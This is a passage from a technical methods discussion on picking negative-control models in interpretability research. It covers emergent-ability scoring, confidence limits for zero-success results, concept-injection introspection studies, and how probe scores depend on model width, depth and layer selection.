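The metric problem became prominent in a debate about emergent abilities, which seem to be missing from small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how the models are scored. As *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes them, "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while linear or continuous metrics show smooth improvement.

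Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and only a perfect answer counts. The expected score is p¹⁰, which is 0.1% for p = 0.5, 2.8% for p = 0.7 and 35% for p = 0.9. A model with p = 0.5 would score zero on a 100-question test about 91% of the time, even though it gets half of the tokens right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a simpler case, in which an underlying score z = a log s + b rises smoothly with scale s. The benchmark records 1 if z exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, so the recorded ability jumps without any sudden change in the model.

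Critics replied that some jumps remain when the metric changes. Du and colleagues rescored their checkpoints on two exam benchmarks, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, using the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities). Both measures still began to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to decide what counts as a jump. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of 8.5, below their threshold, despite the jump from 20% to 90%. Schaeffer and colleagues did allow that some discontinuities could be genuine, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

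A researcher can choose a control without settling this debate by recording the model's probabilities as well as its answers. If Anna's belief shifts the probability of "basket" at all, the sibling isn't a clean negative control. If it doesn't, the metric is unlikely to explain the sibling's failure, but the sibling could still have a weak version of the mechanism or lack an auxiliary skill.

### Fine-tuning the control model

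Fine-tuning can supply an auxiliary skill, such as using the answer format, and it can strengthen a weak mechanism. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used it to predict abilities that prompting didn't yet reveal. They took intermediate checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and tested each one twice on MMLU and GSM8K. The first test gave the model a few examples in the prompt, and the second came after fine-tuning on the task. They described each set of scores by

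performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, B is the score before any improvement, A is the rate of improvement and E is the loss at which improvement starts.

Fine-tuning raised E, so weaker checkpoints began to succeed, and more fine-tuning data raised it further. At equal loss, the shift was about the same for all three model sizes. Snell and colleagues fitted how E depends on the amount of fine-tuning data and used the fit to estimate where prompted models would start to succeed. On four benchmarks, their estimates were within 0.1 nats of the true value. In some cases they needed only models trained with a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared. A prompted model's chance-level score is therefore little evidence of how close the model is to having the ability.

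Success after fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because the training may have created the ability. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) exclude fine-tuned models from *Can LLMs Introspect?* for this reason. Part of the gain can also be trivial. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised B as well, and they attribute most of that increase to superficial features of the training data.

The amount of fine-tuning the control model needs helps show how much of the ability it already had. If 200 examples bring the 1-billion-parameter model from chance to 90% on false beliefs, it probably already had most of what it needed. Failure after 20,000 examples would be much stronger evidence that the ability is absent than prompting alone could provide. Fine-tuning a copy with random weights on the same examples would show how much a model can learn from the examples alone.

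### What zero successes rule out

A model that never succeeds in n trials could still succeed occasionally. As with the ten seeds that all lacked an ability, the 95% upper limit is the success rate at which n independent trials would all fail 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which for large n is close to 3/n.

| Trials without a success | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
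| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 400 | 0.75% |

Ten failures therefore aren't enough to distinguish a sibling that lacks an ability from one that succeeds a quarter of the time. Repeating the same few questions also adds less evidence than the table suggests. If the model can never answer half of all questions, and the researcher asks only two questions 200 times each, there is a 25% chance that the model can answer neither.

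An equivalence test can show that the control model lacks the behaviour. The researcher decides in advance on the smallest effect that would count as present, and concludes that the effect is absent only if the data rule out one that large or larger. A non-significant result from an ordinary significance test isn't enough, because a small enough study will find no significant difference between almost any two models.

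Suppose the target succeeds in 20% of trials and the researcher sets the limit at 2%. A sibling with no successes in 200 trials passes, since its upper limit is 1.5%. No successes in 100 trials would be inconclusive, as would one success in 200, which gives an upper limit of just over 2.3%. Meeting a 2% limit takes at least 149 trials with no successes, and meeting a 1% limit takes at least 299.

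For a score that can fall on either side of chance, the researcher needs a limit in each direction. For the false-belief probe, an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.55 might count as equivalent to chance. Testing each limit at the 5% level amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside that range. The sibling's 0.52 would pass with an interval from 0.49 to 0.55, but not with one from 0.45 to 0.59.

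### Concept injection in Claude models

Research on introspection in language models has run into all of these problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can report a change that a researcher makes to their activations. The method is called concept injection. Lindsey recorded a model's activations after a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. This left a vector v for the concept of bread. He then added it to the residual stream at one layer,

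h′ = h + αv

where α is the strength of the injection. Meanwhile the model read a prompt explaining that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its network and asking whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success if the model said yes, named the concept, reported the injection before writing the concept's name, and stayed coherent.

Lindsey tested nine releases, from Claude 3 to Claude Opus 4.1, on 50 concepts. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The production models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey also injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

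The older releases did worse, but apart from the two Opus models, success wasn't closely related to capability. These releases are weak negative controls because they differ from Opus 4.1 in pretraining and post-training, and some were reluctant to do introspective exercises. To separate ability from reluctance, Lindsey also tested unreleased "helpful-only" versions, which share a production model's pretraining but have post-training that discourages refusals. Some of these often claimed to detect thoughts when there was no injection. Others, including those of Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3, reported injections significantly more often when there was one. None of the base models did better than its own false positive rate.

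Choosing the best layer and strength on the test data also inflates a model's score. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) measured this inflation in Gemma 3 27B, which succeeded in 38% of trials on the 50 concepts used to choose the settings and 33% on 100 new ones. The model never succeeded with injections at layer 21, reached 16% by layer 29 and peaked at layer 37. A researcher who tested only layer 21 would have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

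### The role of post-training

Comparing checkpoints of a single model shows more clearly what post-training contributes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested OLMo-3.1-32B after each stage of its training. The base model often answered yes, it detected an injection, when there hadn't been one. After supervised fine-tuning, the model answered yes 11.5 percentage points less often with an injection than without one. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another, it answered yes 9.8 points more often with an injection. DPO applied directly to the base model gave a gain of 8.4 points, while DPO with shuffled preferences gave almost none.

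The base version of Gemma 3 27B answered "yes" in about 40% of trials whether or not there was an injection. This could mean that it had no mechanism for detecting injections or that it couldn't handle the dialogue. The study therefore also examined the network's internals, and traced detection in the post-trained model to a circuit in which early features respond to the injection and suppress later features that promote the answer "no". The base model lacked this circuit, which is better evidence that it had no detection mechanism than its answers alone.

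The post-trained model's low score was misleading. With a moderate injection, it detected 10.8% of injected concepts. Ablating a direction associated with refusals raised detection to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. Four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters responded similarly. Anyone who used one of these models as a negative control because of its low detection rate might therefore have been measuring its tendency to deny having thoughts.

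### The "confusion" objection

An injection could also raise the rate of yes answers by disrupting the model. The forum post *Introspection or confusion?* tested this on Mistral-Small, which has 22 billion parameters, and several smaller models. It used mainly one vector, for text in capitals, and one control question, whether 1 + 1 = 3. It measured the logit difference, which is how far the score for "Yes" exceeds the score for "No" before the model picks a word. As the injection grew stronger, this difference rose in much the same way for the control question and the question about the injection. The post proposes that noise pushes any confident "no" towards an even split.

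Counting yes and no answers can hide an injection's general push toward yes. Suppose the yes-minus-no logit difference starts at −3 for the introspection question and −6 for the arithmetic question, and an injection adds 4 to both. The model then answers yes to the first (+1) and no to the second (−2), so the control question appears unaffected even though the injection shifted both equally. Both questions therefore need a continuous score.

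Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with 40 combinations of layer and strength. The shifts on the introspection question and on factual questions had a correlation of 0.999 and an average difference of −0.006 logits. In an appendix, they give the same figures for a different set of layers and strengths, and cite them as evidence that the yes answers were genuine. The figures instead support the main text's conclusion that the yes answers were not genuine.

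The objection is weaker against larger models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and found little general bias towards yes. They also asked questions that resembled the introspection prompt more closely. At one layer and strength, Qwen3 claimed in 29% of coherent trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. It reported its own injections more often than it made any of these false claims, but only at certain layers, so the choice of layers matters in a cross-model comparison.

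A report that passes these controls may still reflect something less specific than introspection. In most of the trials where Qwen3 guessed a specific but wrong concept, Lederman and Mahowald found that it named "apple", whatever concept had been injected. They conclude that the model detects that something is unusual but can't identify it. Singh and colleagues compared injections with prompts that only told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in response to these prompts too, and couldn't reliably distinguish the prompts from injections when given a separate answer for each. A smaller sibling could therefore lack the ability to name a concept and still share the general sensitivity to anomalies that produces the yes answers.

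### Prompts and doses that change the result

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a programming model. They injected a concept during the first turn of a conversation, removed it, and then asked the model about it. With a plain prompt, the model's probability of answering "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Researchers can read these probabilities directly, whereas sampling would require about 39,000 answers per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

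The researchers then applied the model's output layer to its intermediate layers, a technique called the logit lens. The probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100% near layer 60 of 64 in some conditions, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. Adding a document about how a transformer might access its earlier states raised the final probability to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. An equivalence test with a limit of 1% would have found no ability under the plain prompt, but that result would not have shown that the model lacked it.

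The prompt also affected which model looked best. The table shows accuracy averaged over trials with and without an injection, so 50% is chance.

| Model | Plain prompt | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

Llama's 37.9% is below chance, which means an injection made "yes" less likely. The injection still affected the answer, so a score below chance isn't evidence that the behaviour is absent. Singh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection in their set-up, so the same model could pass as a negative control in one study and as a positive example in another.

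These results have limits. Injection had little effect on questions with obvious answers, but it shifted answers to trick questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. In some conditions, these shifts were larger than the shift on the introspection question. The model could pick out several of nine injected concepts from a list, which generic noise wouldn't explain, but it never identified cats or bread.

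The strength of the injection can matter as much as the prompt. *Same size, different mind*, a small replication by bamdad, tested Qwen2.5 models on six concepts, with 216 trials per model. At first no model showed the effect, not even Coder-32B, in which others had reported it. The controls without an injection were clean, and the judge correctly scored an ideal answer. But the injection had barely changed the models' next-token probabilities, and its effect was only slightly larger than that of a random vector. The injection strength came from an earlier study with a different purpose and was 4 to 18 times too low.

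With a dose set in advance from Lindsey's method, Coder-32B succeeded in 5 of 216 trials. The general-purpose Instruct models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, still had no successes. The smallest model's result is uninformative because only 0.5% of its replies were coherent. The 32-billion-parameter Instruct model was coherent in 94% of trials and claimed to detect a thought in 47%, but it never named the right one.

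bamdad suggests that post-training explains the difference between the two 32-billion-parameter models, while acknowledging that luck could account for some of it. The numbers leave plenty of room for luck. The exact 95% interval for 5 successes in 216 runs from about 0.8% to 5.3%, and a two-sided Fisher test of 5 against 0 gives p = 0.06. That calculation also treats the trials as independent, although they share six concepts.

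### The null result on Llama 3.1 405B

An independent researcher tried to reproduce Lindsey's result on Llama 3.1 405B and reported no successes in 400 trials and no false positives in 80. The researcher tentatively concluded that the effect depends on Anthropic's post-training and perhaps on the scale of its largest models.

The 400 trials covered only two concepts, love and text in capitals, each at five strengths and with two prompts. Each combination therefore had only 20 trials, and zero successes in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. The main injections were at layer 84 of 126, about two thirds of the way through the network, the depth at which Claude had done best. Further tests at layers 70, 90 and 100 also found nothing. The model ran with its weights compressed to 8 bits, which could also have affected the result.

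Lederman and Mahowald tested the same model in 26,272 trials, using 821 concepts at eight layers and four strengths. At layer 30 it reported 31.7% of injections and correctly named the concept in 12.9% of trials. At layer 70 it reported 4.3% of injections, and at layer 80 it correctly named the concept in 0.7% of trials. These rates exclude incoherent replies, which count as failures under Lindsey's criteria.

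If the success rate near layer 84 is also about 0.7%, 400 independent trials would give no successes about 6% of the time, and more often once incoherent replies are counted as failures. The null result is therefore compatible with a model that detects injections fairly well at a much earlier layer. It does suggest that the best layer for Claude isn't the best for Llama.

### A test that doesn't depend on saying yes

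Asking a model where a concept was injected, rather than whether one was injected, avoids the bias towards answering yes. Hahami and colleagues showed models several numbered sentences, injected a concept into the activations for one of them, and asked for its number. With five sentences, chance is 20%. At the best layer and injection strength, Llama 3.2 1B scored no higher than chance, Llama 3.2 3B scored about 65%, and Llama 3.1 8B scored about 88%.

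On these results, the 1B looks like a good negative control for the 8B. Its failure is less likely to come from poor settings, because the researchers searched layers and strengths in every model. But they then fine-tuned the 1B on examples with ten sentences, where chance is 10%. After about 2,000 examples, its average score across layers and strengths rose from 9.6% to 60.6%. Training with random vectors in place of concepts raised it only to 14.9%.

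Hahami and colleagues conclude that the 1B already had what it needed for introspection, but their transfer test only partly supports this. The model had to identify which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, and training on locations raised its average from 30.2% to 52.2%, where chance is 50%. It reached 100% at the best settings, so something did transfer, but not reliably. The fine-tuning may have built a new mechanism or connected an existing one to the answer. Meta made the 1B by pruning the 8B, so some of the 8B's mechanisms may remain in it. Either way, the 1B's chance-level score shows that it didn't do the task but doesn't rule out that it had some of what the task requires.

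### Control over internal states

Some introspection-related effects appear in every sibling model tested so far. Lindsey asked models to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured the cosine similarity between their activations and the word's concept vector. In every Claude model, the similarity was higher when the model was told to think about the word, and the gap was generally larger in the earlier and less capable models.

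A later replication, using 50 words and 50 sentences per word, found the same effect in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. The gap showed no clear trend with size, although there were too few models per family to rule one out. Because even models below a billion parameters showed the effect, the researchers suspect a simple attention mechanism that marks some tokens as important. A small sibling from these families can't serve as a negative control for this effect, but would be convenient for studying it.

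The replication didn't compare raw similarities between models, because the same number can mean different things in each. Cosine similarity is

cos(h, v) = h·v / (|h| |v|)

so it depends on everything in the activation h, including parts unrelated to the concept. Suppose a concept contributes 10 units to an activation vector of length 50, giving a similarity of 0.2. If another model has the same contribution but also one massive activation of 500 units at right angles to it, the similarity falls to 0.02. Gemma 3 has such activations, and its raw results were very noisy until the researchers subtracted the average activation.

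The similarity expected by chance also depends on a model's width. Two random directions in d dimensions have a typical similarity of about 1/√d, which is 0.031 for a width of 1,024 and 0.014 for a width of 5,120. A similarity of 0.05 is therefore much more surprising in the wider model. To put the models on a common scale, the researchers divided each word's gap by its standard deviation across sentences. They also searched for the peak at the same 19 relative depths in every model, so that deeper models wouldn't have more chances to score high.

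## How width, depth and layer choice affect probe comparisons

A linear probe has one weight for each dimension of the residual stream, so it has 512 weights on Pythia-70M and 4,096 on Pythia-6.9B. A researcher can also try the probe on 32 layers of the larger model but only 6 of the smaller one. These differences in width and depth, along with the choice of layer, can lower the score of a sibling that has the property being probed for, or raise the score of a target that lacks it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, notes that people take a low score to mean that the property isn't present in the representations, so a sibling's low score can be misread.

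### Fitting random labels

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how often a linear classifier can separate points that have random labels. Suppose n points in d dimensions are in general position, which roughly means that they have no special alignments, such as three points on a line. The share of all possible labellings that a classifier with an offset can fit perfectly is

P(at most d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin)

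The probability that random binary labels on n points in general position in d dimensions are linearly separable is 1 if n is at most d + 1, and one half at n = 2(d + 1). In high dimensions, it drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 within a narrow range around n = 2d, so random labels are usually separable when n is below 2d.

With 2,000 stories, a probe on Pythia-6.9B can fit every possible labelling, as can a probe on Pythia 1B or 1.4B, which have a width of 2,048. A probe on the 410M model, which has a width of 1,024, can fit about 87% of labellings. For Pythia-70M, the share is practically zero. It equals the chance of getting at most 512 heads in 1,999 fair coin tosses, and 512 is about 22 standard deviations below the average. A perfect score on the training stories is therefore no evidence of a real pattern in Pythia-6.9B, but it would be strong evidence of one in Pythia-70M.

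Differences in width matter less in practice because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) probed seven models with widths from 768 to 4,096 for signs that an answer to a trivia question was wrong. Just 97 to 184 directions captured 95% of the variance in each model's activations. A probe could still fit random labels by putting very large weights on the remaining directions, but a penalty on large weights discourages this.

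Researchers normally report scores on held-out examples, where random labels give an AUROC of 0.5 on average at any width. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports 0.500 ± 0.003 in such a test. Cover's result is about fitting the training set, so it doesn't by itself imply that the wider model will have a higher held-out score.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Memorisation can raise held-out scores when the same words appear in both the training and the test sentences. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can get these tags right only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. They defined selectivity as

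selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer did about as well on real tags, at 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

Hewitt and Liang also showed how this can distort a comparison. The linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have scored higher only because individual words are easier to recognise there. A wider model could outscore its narrower sibling for the same reason if words are easier to recognise in the wider model.

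*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity on the grounds that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the measure. It describes a probe that looked the least selective of those tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite, and it questions the assumption that the probe must learn the control task's random tags without help from the representations.

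A control task also needs something that recurs, and a false-belief story may appear only once. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) avoids this problem by using positions instead of words. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from one point in a model's written reasoning will help the model answer directly, and states from earlier points help more often. One control shuffles the labels among states from the same position, leaving position as the only information a probe can use. The real probes outperform this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5 7B. For false beliefs, a researcher could shuffle labels among stories written from the same template to see how much of each model's score comes from recognising the template.

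### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how hard it is to reach a given accuracy. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block without any compression. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block, and they repeat this until Bob has all the labels. The total length in bits is

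L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of classes, and p_i is the probability assigned by the probe trained on the first i blocks. A short code means that a probe can learn the labels from few examples.

On ELMo's embedding layer, accuracy was higher for random tags (96.3%) than for real ones (93.7%), which is the wrong order. The code for the random tags was much longer, though, at 302 kilobits against 173 for the real tags. Across the ten probe designs Voita and Titov tried on this layer, accuracy gave the wrong order in eight, while code length gave the right order in all ten.

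The experiments didn't compare models of different widths. Code length doesn't correct for width, because it depends on how fast a probe learns, which can depend on the number of dimensions. A long code is also ambiguous, since the concept may be absent or only weakly represented.

### Width and scores on new examples

Whether extra width helps or hurts on new examples depends on the noise, the number of examples and the regularisation. Suppose the activations for true-belief and false-belief stories form two clouds, with a standard deviation of 1 in each of d directions. The centre of each cloud is a distance m from the midpoint between them. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the two classes' average activations as its direction. After training on n stories, half from each class, its AUROC on new stories is about

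Φ(√2 m² / √(m² + d/n))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term d/n is noise from estimating the averages, and it grows with width.

| Training | Width 512, m = 1 | Width 4,096, m = 1 | Width 4,096, m = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 stories, all directions | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 2,000 stories, all directions | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 200 stories, 100 directions | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

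The models in the first two columns separate the stories equally well, but the wider one scores lower when the probe uses every direction. The wide model in the last column separates the stories more clearly than the narrow model, yet it still scores lower with 200 stories. Regularisation can reverse this ranking. In the bottom row, the probe uses only 100 directions, assumed to include the one that separates the classes, and the last column's model moves from slightly behind the narrow model to well ahead of it. Using 2,000 stories also puts it ahead.

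A least-squares probe without a penalty also tends to do worst when its number of weights is close to the number of training examples. With 2,000 stories, Pythia 1B and 1.4B could therefore score below both narrower and wider siblings. A moderate penalty largely removes this dip.

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* found a pattern like the one in the table. A probe limited to three directions beat logistic regression on all dimensions with 200 examples or fewer, but did worse with 500 or more. Real activations aren't equally noisy in every direction, though, so width may matter less than the formula suggests. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) trained probes to sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories, with five examples per category. Accuracy fell to 0.72 for a model with 4,096 dimensions. It stayed there when the same activations were projected down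 to 1,024 dimensions, so something about that model other than its width caused the drop.

### Learning curves

The best evidence on model size and the number of training examples comes from Wu and Wei's *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), which trained probes on 20 base models from five families, with 32 to a million labels per model. One task was to tell true statements from false ones that differed only in the answer, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence ending in "Marine Corps". The probe used every layer at every token and was tested on kinds of fact that weren't in the training set.

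For Qwen2.5, they found that the error E, defined as 1 − AUROC, roughly follows

E(N, D) = F + (0.5 − F) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N), with F = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions, D is the number of labels, and F is the error that remains with unlimited labels. The formula gives these AUROCs:

| Labels | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

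More than half of the gap between the 0.5B and 72B models at 1,000 labels disappears with enough labels. With only 1,000, the 0.5B looks barely able to distinguish true statements from false ones. When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, the 0.5B needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best score, and the 72B needed 240. The 72B's probe has far more weights, so any handicap from its width must be small compared with how much more clearly the model separates true statements from false ones.

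The formula misses the measurements by about 0.03 on average and by 0.115 at worst, and its constants change with the family, the task and the type of probe. It still shows why a false-belief probe that scores 0.52 on a small sibling after 1,000 stories is weak evidence that the sibling doesn't represent false beliefs. The researcher should train the probe on increasing numbers of stories and plot the scores. If the score is still rising at the last point, the probe needs more stories before the models can be compared. If the score has stayed at 0.52 from 1,000 to 30,000 stories, a shortage of examples is an unlikely explanation, although the score could still rise with more.

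Few researchers have 30,000 good false-belief stories, and generating them from templates adds surface patterns that the probe can use. The test set also has to be large enough. In one comparison in *On the data requirements of probing* (2022), 1,024 test examples were too few to show that BERT's representations were better than those of GloVe, an older set of word vectors, but 4,096 were enough.

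### Searching more layers

Researchers often probe every layer and report the best one, which gives the deeper model more chances to score well by luck. If a probe detects nothing, the standard deviation of its AUROC on a test set with n₁ positive and n₀ negative examples is

√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₀))

which is 0.029 for 200 examples of each class. Over 18 independent layers, the largest distance from 0.5 would average about 0.06. Over 80 layers, the number in Llama 3.1 70B, it would average about 0.08. A search alone would therefore put the deeper model ahead by about 0.02 when neither model has the concept. If the researcher counts only scores above 0.5, both figures are about 0.01 lower.

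Layers aren't independent, because each one only adds to the residual stream. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) uses every second layer, since neighbouring layers often encode similar information. If the 18 layers behaved like 12 independent ones and the 80 like 30, the expected distances would be 0.056 and 0.067, and the gap would shrink to 0.01. The bias matters when comparing 0.56 with 0.58, but it can't explain a rise from 0.52 to 0.95 or a large, steady trend across a model family.

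Small models can also have noisier scores because they answer few questions correctly. Roy and colleagues labelled each trivia answer by whether the model got it right, and Pythia-160M was right on only 48 of 500 questions, which raises the standard deviation of its AUROC to 0.044. They report the best AUROC over 12 layers and five token positions, and the best of 60 independent attempts would reach about 0.60 by chance. Pythia-160M's 0.583 is therefore no evidence of a signal.

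They conclude that no reliable signal exists below 400 million parameters, but GPT-2 small, with 117 million, is a counterexample. Its best AUROC was 0.677, well above the 0.59 expected by chance and higher than those of Pythia-6.9B (0.660) and Qwen2.5-7B (0.671).

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested the main directions of variation in every layer of a BERT with random weights for a correlation with the sentiment of 300 film reviews. Without correction for multiple tests, some reached p < 0.05. A simple precaution is to divide the significance threshold by the number of layers, as *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) does for models with up to 49 layers. Its weakest headline AUROC, 0.686 on 423 examples, still easily met the stricter threshold for significance.

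That correction protects the significance test but leaves the score inflated, which nested selection fixes. The researcher sets aside a fifth of the stories, chooses the layer by cross-validation on the rest, tests that layer once on the stories set aside, and repeats this until each fifth has been set aside once. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probed models of brain recordings, choosing the layer on separate validation data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, a middle layer had seemed better than the output only because the researchers had chosen it on the test data. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* estimated a smaller inflation of no more than 0.010.

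Nested selection uses up examples, and it may choose different layers on different splits. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) repeated the procedure on 50 splits of its data and chose layer 30 in 16 of them, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8. The resulting score measures the whole procedure, including the search, rather than any particular layer. A deeper model also keeps any real advantage it gets from having more layers to choose from.

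### Representations that move between layers

A researcher can avoid searching for the best layer by fixing one in advance, but the same layer number is relatively earlier in a deeper model, where the representation may not be fully formed yet. Using the same relative depth is better, although the best relative depth can also change with model size.

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained probes to detect hallucinations in three Qwen3 models. The median best layer, for activations taken just before the answer, was 19 of 28 in the 0.6B, 25 of 36 in the 8B and 53 of 64 in the 32B. Copying the relative depth from the 0.6B to the 32B would place the probe at about layer 43, ten layers too early. The best layer's distance from the end varied less, at 9, 11 and 11 layers. The best relative depth also changed with the questions, from 58% for trivia to 83% for medical exams, so a rule that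 works for one concept may fail for another. Probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, raise the same difficulty.

For some concepts, the choice of layer hardly matters. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) probed a LLaMA, a Qwen and a Gemma model for truthfulness, for sentiment and on PopQA, a set of factual questions. From three eighths of the depth onwards, scores differed by at most 0.04 between layers. A poor choice of layer is therefore a more convincing explanation for a null result when the concept is hard to detect or its scores peak in only a few layers. Plotting the score at every layer of both models will usually show which case applies.

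The last layer is a risky default for small models. Godey and colleagues found that the last-layer activations of the smallest Pythia models degenerate late in training. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (Li and Kim, 2026) later used the last layer for all 25 of its models, including nine sizes of Pythia, and acknowledges that the choice of layer can substantially affect accuracy.

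### Concepts that share neurons

In superposition, a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap. A method that examines only a few neurons at a time can therefore easily miss a concept in a small model.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained sparse probes for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each probe could use only a limited number of neurons from the MLP layers, with the limit ranging from 1 to 256. In Pythia-1B, no single neuron responded only to the phrase "social security". Three neurons that each responded to many unrelated phrases could together identify it almost perfectly, because the other phrases that activated each one were mostly different.

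On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature. Features for programming languages and facts about people became concentrated in fewer neurons as models grew, but those for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. Some simple text features, such as capitalisation, were most concentrated in the smallest models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a large model can split a general feature into specific ones, with separate neurons for abbreviations, shouting and constants in code. A search for a single "all capitals" neuron might then find one in the small model and none in the large one.

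A feature that needs several neurons may be in superposition, but it could also be a combination of simpler features, as "living female footballer" might be.

An ordinary linear probe can read a concept from any number of neurons, so superposition doesn't hide the concept completely, but it does add interference. If a model of width d has 20 other features active in random directions, each as strong as the concept, the interference along the concept's direction has a standard deviation of about √(20/d) times the concept's strength. That is 0.20 at a width of 512 and 0.07 at 4,096. The narrow model would need a stronger signal or more training examples to reach the same score. The wide model's advantage would shrink if it had more features active at once.

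### Matching the number of dimensions

Projecting the wider model's activations down to the narrower model's width gives both probes the same number of inputs and weights, but the projection can discard information about the concept. In the two-cloud example, a random projection from 4,096 dimensions to 512 keeps about an eighth of the squared distance between the centres and leaves the noise in each remaining direction unchanged. For m = 1, the best possible AUROC would fall from 0.92 to 0.69.

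The loss is smaller if the activations vary mainly in a few directions that also contain the concept, as the bank-question result suggests. Other data require a very large projection. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) used image models to predict brain activity and needed 30,000 to 50,000 dimensions to match the score without a projection.

Principal component analysis keeps the directions with the most variance, but these may have little to do with the concept. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reduced 10,752 inputs to 128 components and kept only 52.7% of the variance. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the most informative dimensions for each model, as long as they use separate data to choose them. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2022) compared probes on subsets of 10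 to 500 dimensions of a multilingual BERT, and found that some grammatical properties in some languages need more dimensions than others. A concept could also need more dimensions in one model than in another, so the same number of dimensions may capture more of the concept in one of them. If two siblings rank differently at full width and at a matched width, the researcher shouldn't attribute their ranking to the concept.

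### A concept that both models have

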